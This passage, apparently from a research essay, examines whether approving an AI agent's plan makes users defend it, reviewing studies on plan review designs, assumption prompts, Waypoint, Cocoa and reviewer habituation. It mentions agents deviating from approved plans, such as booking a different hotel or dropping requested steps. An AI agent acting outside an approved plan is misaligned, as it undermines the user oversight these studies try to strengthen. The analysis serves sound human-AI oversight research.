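If an agent books a different hotel from the one in the approved plan, the traveller may not notice, and may readily explain why they wanted the hotel they got. Unlike the jam tasters, the traveller can reread the plan. But a user's fluent explanation of why they approved a plan is weak evidence that they judged it before pressing Accept.

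### One plan and no rival

Most agents offer a single plan for the user to accept or reject, which removes much of what produced the effect in these experiments. In Brehm's study, about half of the change after a close choice came from women thinking less of the product they gave up. A traveller who accepts the only plan offered has no rejected plan to think less of. If that plan looks fine and the alternative is no plan, the decision is also about as easy as choosing the better of two gambles.

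A user who accepts plans all day may hardly feel that they are choosing, which could weaken the effect, as the vacation study suggests. However, a large experiment casts doubt on how much the feeling of free choice matters. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being reminded that this was voluntary, and others were told to write one. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that the volunteers will move further toward the view they argued for, but the two groups' attitudes didn't differ significantly.

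Attitudes did differ between people who argued against their own opinion and people who wrote about something neutral. Writing arguments may therefore matter more than feeling free. If so, a user who writes to a colleague explaining why the agent's plan is good could become more attached to it than a user who only clicks Accept.

Saying yes or no might be enough to bias what people remember. Mather and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Dellarosa and Bourne in which people decided whether to hospitalize an imaginary patient. They later recalled more of the information that supported their decision than of the information that didn't. But they may already have remembered the supporting facts better when they decided, and chosen as they did for that reason.

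Revising a plan can also create a choice between two plans, since a user who sends back the first draft and accepts the second has rejected one and chosen the other. In one version of Mather and colleagues' roommate experiment, students crossed out the roommate they didn't want instead of circling the one they did, and their memories still favored the one they kept. A user who has sent back a poor draft may therefore remember the revised plan as better than it was.

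### Choosing among several plans

The bias should be stronger when an agent offers several plans. Suppose the traveller can fly early and stay near the conference, fly later and stay on a canal, or go by train. Each plan has something the others lack, so any choice gives the traveller a reason to play down what they gave up.

How close the decision is should also matter. In Brehm's experiment, among women who read reports on the products they had chosen between, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected products grew by 0.79 points after a close choice but only 0.11 after an easy one. The difference between close and easy choices was smaller, and not significant, among women who read reports on other products.

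However, offering three nearly identical plans should do little to make users defend the one they choose. Brehm reasoned that someone who chooses between two identical cars has nothing to regret. By accident, 30 of the women in his experiment chose between similar products, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill. In three of the four groups of these women, the chosen product became less appealing relative to the rejected one. The groups had only 4 to 11 women each, so this is weak evidence.

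Adding a "none of these" button might make users stick with their choice for longer. In *Staying the Course*, Schrift and Parker (2014) argue that people learn something about themselves from the options they turn down. Someone who picks one path over another learns which they prefer. If doing nothing was also an option, they also learn that they think the path is worth taking. They propose that this second lesson makes people persist when they run into difficulty.

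A user who approves a single plan has no other plan to compare it with, so approving it may do little to improve their opinion of it. But because they could have said no, approving it may still make them reluctant to abandon it. That reluctance is useful if the agent hits a harmless delay, but risky if the difficulty is the first sign that the return flight is on the wrong day.

### Reading a warning after the decision

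Brehm's early work gives some idea of how people take bad news about something they have chosen. The reports Brehm handed out each listed two or three good points and two or three bad ones. According to the report on the sandwich grill, its surface was easy to clean, but leaving it hot and closed for seven or eight minutes could damage the plates.

After reading a report, women lowered their ratings of a gift by 0.40 points, of a product they had chosen easily by 0.30, and of one they had chosen in a close decision by only 0.04. The women who had found it hardest to choose seemed the most forgiving, but this may be due to which women Brehm excluded. The study left out those who chose the product they had rated lower, so the women who remained after a close choice may have liked their product more than their first rating showed, and so had more reason to discount its faults.

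People also remember more of the evidence that supports their verdict. Mather and colleagues describe a study in which people heard an unsolved detective story and decided which of two characters was guilty. They later recalled and recognized more clues against the character they had accused than against the other. As with the imaginary patient, some of those clues may have led them to the verdict.

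A plan may benefit from this kind of bias even if no one has approved it. In *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, Russo and Chaxel (2010) compared people who saw television commercials before objective information about two products with people who saw the commercials afterward. A commercial that came first made its product the early favorite, and people then interpreted the information in that product's favor, though they had not yet decided anything.

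A traveller who sees only one plan on the screen prefers it from the start. They may therefore interpret a warning in the plan's favor as soon as they finish reading the six steps, whether or not they press Accept. Pressing it could then strengthen this tendency.

### The same plan, chosen, approved or assigned

None of these experiments used an AI agent. To test the bias with one, a researcher could give four groups the same flawed plan. The first group would choose it over another plan, and the second would approve or reject it without seeing an alternative. The researcher would tell the third group that the agent had picked the plan at random from two, and the fourth that the agent had picked it to suit them. Benney and Henkel's results suggest that people in the fourth group might defend the plan as much as those who chose it.

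All participants would rate the chance that the plan is right, see the same sign of trouble as the agent works, and then rate the plan again. At another point, they would see an equally informative reassuring message. A participant who accepts the good news but discounts the bad is defending the plan, since someone who was just stubborn would ignore both.

The researcher should compare how much people's confidence changes after a warning, not just how sure they are at the end. Suppose the warning appears twice as often with flawed plans as with sound ones, so that it should halve the odds that the plan is right. A person who is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, which should fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. A person who is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1, which should fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The second person is still surer than the first, even though both gave the warning its full weight.

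| How people got the plan | Sure before the warning | Sure after it | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picked it at random | 80% | 67% | 2 |
| Approved it with a yes | 90% | 82% | 2 |
| Chose it over another plan | 80% | 76% | 1.3 |

Here, approving the plan made people more confident in it but didn't affect how they read the warning. Choosing it over another plan didn't make people more confident at first, but it made them less willing to listen to the warning. A researcher who looked only at the final ratings would think the approvers were the more biased group.

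As in any test of approval, the average for the yes-or-no group would have to include the people who said no. The group that chose between two plans is harder to assess, because people who picked the flawed plan probably liked it better before choosing.

A study could avoid this problem by borrowing a method from choice blindness experiments. Everyone would choose between two similar plans, and the agent would then carry out the one they had rejected. A randomly chosen half would be told about the switch, and the other half would be shown the rejected plan as if they had chosen it. Both groups would start with a plan they had liked less, so if those who thought they had chosen it gave the warning less weight, the reason would be their belief that they had said yes to it.

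## Can plan review be designed so that trust follows plan quality?

People may defend a plan once they have approved it, so a good time to make them question it is just before they approve it. Designers can do this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that people can't get past without thinking about the task. For example, a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), such steps have made people less likely to follow wrong advice from AI, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

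### Two questions about a plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested two forcing functions on AI plans. In their study, 214 people each did five writing tasks with an AI tool. For each task, the tool showed a plan of four or six steps and then a finished draft that followed it. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o.

| Task | Error planted in the plan |
|---|---|
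| Write a short library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyze reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganize the minutes of a city council meeting | A missing step |
| Summarize a news article | Irrelevant steps |

Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, went through one of four procedures, rated them again, and wrote feedback for the AI. One group of 45 picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed when writing it. Another group of 50 picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 answered both questions, and the other 60 just clicked "Proceed". The researchers counted feedback as accurate if the participant identified the planted error, or found no error when there was none.

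Each question could help. Step 4 of the Amsterdam plan books a flight home on Wednesday, which assumes that the conference will be over by then. A traveller who states that assumption can check it against the conference program. The what-if question makes people imagine the plan failing, which should counteract the tendency to picture it going smoothly. But a traveller who asks what would happen if step 4 failed will probably imagine being stuck in Amsterdam, and so realise that the flight matters but not that its date is wrong. If they consider another step more critical, they may not look at step 4 at all.

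The two questions also gave participants different amounts of help. For the assumptions question, GPT-4o had written possible answers for each step, and participants could choose one or write their own. The what-if question used a standard template. Any advantage of the assumptions question may therefore come from participants reading specific claims about the plan rather than thinking about assumptions.

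The experiment was closer to checking finished work with a plan beside it than to approving a plan before an agent acts. Participants saw the finished draft before they answered, whereas a user in plan mode has only the plan. In separate interviews, five of 12 people concentrated on the draft first.

### Fewer missed errors, compared with what?

People who named an assumption missed the fewest planted errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The published test statistic implies that their miss rates differed by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance the most.

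However, the significant difference was between the two groups that each answered one question. Neither they nor the group that answered both questions differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". The tests also treat each participant's answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Missing fewer errors could just reflect general wariness, so researchers also need to count underreliance, which here means finding fault with a sound plan. If overreliance and underreliance are both shares between 0 and 1, then

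discrimination = 1 − overreliance − underreliance

The assumptions group made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the what-if group, so they seem to have been better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just more critical. But the difference in underreliance wasn't significant, and it comes from only two tasks, one of them a warm-up with a 45-word draft.

The groups may also have differed in who stayed until the end. The researchers assigned people to the four procedures in turn, so the groups should have started out about equal, but the assumptions group finished with a quarter fewer people than the "Proceed" group. If the least patient people left, those who remained would have been more careful even without the question. But annoyance with the question isn't an obvious reason for leaving, since the group that answered both questions finished with 59 people.

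### An appendix that points the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. It should be more reliable than the simple comparisons, but it appears to contradict them. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions question as with "Proceed". The model's estimate of feedback accuracy for the "Proceed" group is 52%, which is odds of 52 to 48, or 1.08. Multiplying those odds by 0.45 gives 0.49, which is an accuracy of 33% with the assumptions question.

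| Group | Rank in the main results | Accuracy in the model | Accuracy if the model is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| "Proceed" | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The model's ranking of the groups is the exact reverse of the ranking in the main results, although the appendix describes the two as consistent. The most likely explanation is that the model predicts wrong answers and the paper labels them as right ones. This would also explain why people appear to do better on the flawed plans in the model, when they did worse on them in the main results. The appendix also concludes that the assumptions question "reduced their likelihood of incorrectly detecting" errors, which makes sense only if a lower number is better.

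If the labels are reversed, the odds of accurate feedback were about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions question as with "Proceed" (1 divided by 0.45). If the labels are correct, the question made accurate feedback less likely. The appendix also gives two p-values for this comparison, *p* = 0.002, which would be strong evidence of a difference, and *p* = 0.33, which would be no evidence of one. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment doesn't establish that naming an assumption is better than clicking "Proceed".

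### Second thoughts

The readiness ratings come close to the before-and-after measure that a test of plan approval needs. People who named an assumption changed their rating most often, followed by those who answered both questions, those who answered only the what-if question, and those who clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group changed their ratings significantly more often than the what-if and "Proceed" groups, but the test statistics imply gaps of no more than about 12 percentage points. The differences were no longer significant once the statistical model accounted for variation between people and tasks.

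The paper counts changes in trust ratings regardless of direction, so a drop from 5 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 3 to 5. If the questions calibrated trust, ratings should have fallen for the three flawed plans and held steady or risen for the two sound ones. Ratings changed more often for the flawed plans, but not significantly. The researchers already have the data to report the direction of the changes, which would be more informative about trust than anything else in the experiment.

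How helpful people find a question is a poor guide to how well it works. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. People who answered both questions rated them significantly more helpful than either of the other groups rated theirs, but they didn't miss significantly fewer errors than any other group. In the interviews, where everyone tried both questions and the "Proceed" button, six of 12 people preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, but when asked about assumptions, they realized that the plan relied on information the AI didn't have.

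### Building the assumptions into the plan

Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues tested with 16 developers, has the agent list its assumptions. Each has a label showing what supports it: something in the project's code, an outside source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing. The plan also lists important decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected. Developers can reject both assumptions and decisions, and can edit the text directly.

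In principle, this could help users tell good plans from bad ones, because a plan built on guesses would look different from one built on evidence. If the Amsterdam plan included the line "The conference ends on Wednesday (unsupported)", the traveller would know to check the date. But the agent also writes the labels. If it has misread the conference program, it may cite the program as evidence for the wrong date, and the label would make the mistake more convincing. The green ticks may have had the same effect in the review interface that made people surer of wrong answers.

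Developers felt more in control with Waypoint than with an ordinary plan mode (4.13 vs. 3.25 out of 5). They found it much easier to give feedback on particular parts of the plan (4.71 vs. 2.86) and felt better able to judge its assumptions (3.81 vs. 3.13). They made 56 comments but edited the text directly only twice. The spreadsheet users similarly left most of their editing features unused.

Some of this sense of control was justified. Felder and colleagues traced 51 of the developers' requests from the accepted plans into the finished code. Agents carried out 31 of 33 requests made with Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 made in plan mode. Most of the seven they missed in plan mode were about tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence that it has met each of the plan's checks, so those instructions, rather than the review,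 may explain the better result.

The evidence on judgment is weaker. When asked to compare the two tools, 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but they did no better on the quiz.

### Deciding step by step

Users can judge some steps of a plan better after seeing the results of earlier ones. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets researchers switch between planning and carrying out a plan. The agent works inside a document and suggests several plans for answering a question. The user picks one, edits it, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time, correct the results, and change the rest of the plan before going on. For example, if an early step finds the wrong papers, the user can replace them before the agent writes a summary.

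This lets users act on their trust in particular steps, which a single Accept button doesn't. A traveller could let the agent search for flights but choose the return flight themselves. It also helps with plans that are sound but leave something important undecided, such as the Japan trip in He and colleagues' experiment, where the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. A user who sees the itinerary before the agent continues can reject it. The approach suits searches and drafts better than bookings, since seeing the result of a step is little help if the user can't undo it.

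In a lab study, 16 researchers each did one task from their own work with Cocoa and another with a chat assistant that used the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer toward something helpful (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat), and none rated it lower than chat. They didn't find Cocoa significantly harder to use, or its results significantly more useful. With Cocoa, they spent about a third of the session only looking at the agent's output and 15% correcting it, compared with more than half and 3% with chat.

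In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those involving strategy, close reading or new ideas. One usually kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and said, "I don't trust the agent" with that. This sounds like trust that varies with the task, as it should. But another said the agent's search steps gave them "more faith" that they had covered the field, and nobody checked whether the coverage was complete. Feng and colleagues didn't ask for trust ratings or plant any flaws, so the study can't show whether people kept the steps the agent would have got wrong.

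### Better judgment or a different level of trust

No study clearly shows that any of these designs improves discrimination compared with ordinary approval.

| Design | Compared with | Sense of control and trust | Telling sound work from flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an assumption | What-if question | Readiness ratings changed more often, direction not reported | Probably better |
| Name an assumption | Clicking "Proceed" | Readiness ratings changed more often, direction not reported | Unclear, as the analyses conflict |
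| Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode | Both higher | Not tested |
| Cocoa | Chat assistant | Easier to steer, trust not rated | Not tested |

Ghosh and colleagues planted errors but didn't report whether ratings rose or fell, while Felder and colleagues measured trust but planted no errors. A study could easily combine the two methods by having developers review sound plans and plans with known flaws, some in Waypoint and some in an ordinary plan mode, and rate their trust in each. Felder and colleagues found that trust was about half a point higher with Waypoint. Measuring that gain separately for sound and flawed plans would show whether Waypoint helps developers judge which plans to trust or raises their trust regardless of quality.

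Review took more than twice as long with Waypoint, and ten extra minutes with an ordinary plan might have helped developers just as much. The experiment should therefore give developers the same amount of time with each tool, or at least record how long they spend.

### When the extra step becomes routine

A more general objection to all these designs is that people get used to them. A question that makes a traveller think at first may later be clicked through without thought. One of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people answered the questions for only five tasks within an hour. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so it would be hard to tell whether a question was losing its effect or the tasks were getting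 harder.

The best long-term evidence comes from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

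Yu and colleagues think reviewers were mostly approving out of habit, but they can't rule out that the agents' code got better. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the code would approve more of it while still inspecting it just as closely. But the drop in comments doesn't show less inspection, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that better code wasn't the explanation. However, the two are hard to separate because each person's review count rises with the date.

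People may also review carefully at one checkpoint but not at the next. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since many actions are harmless, but the survey gives little reason to expect developers who study an agent's plan to study its later requests as well.

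Waypoint's designers tried to avoid the problem by requiring fewer answers. The tool treats every assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. This lets developers focus on the doubtful assumptions, but it also makes an unread assumption look the same as a checked one. In seven of the 32 planning sessions in the study, the developer made no comments or requests.

Another option is to save the extra step for plans where a mistake would be serious. One developer said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but the faster plan mode for a small bug fix. This works if people can tell in advance which plans are risky, but a routine trip with the wrong return date doesn't look risky.

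The agent could also ask for a fact that only the user knows. Before displaying the Amsterdam plan, it could ask which evening the traveller wants to fly home, and highlight step 4 if the dates disagree. The traveller can't answer by pressing Enter, and the comparison doesn't depend on how carefully they read the plan. But this check catches only the mistakes that a designer thought to ask about, so the traveller would still have to read the other five steps.
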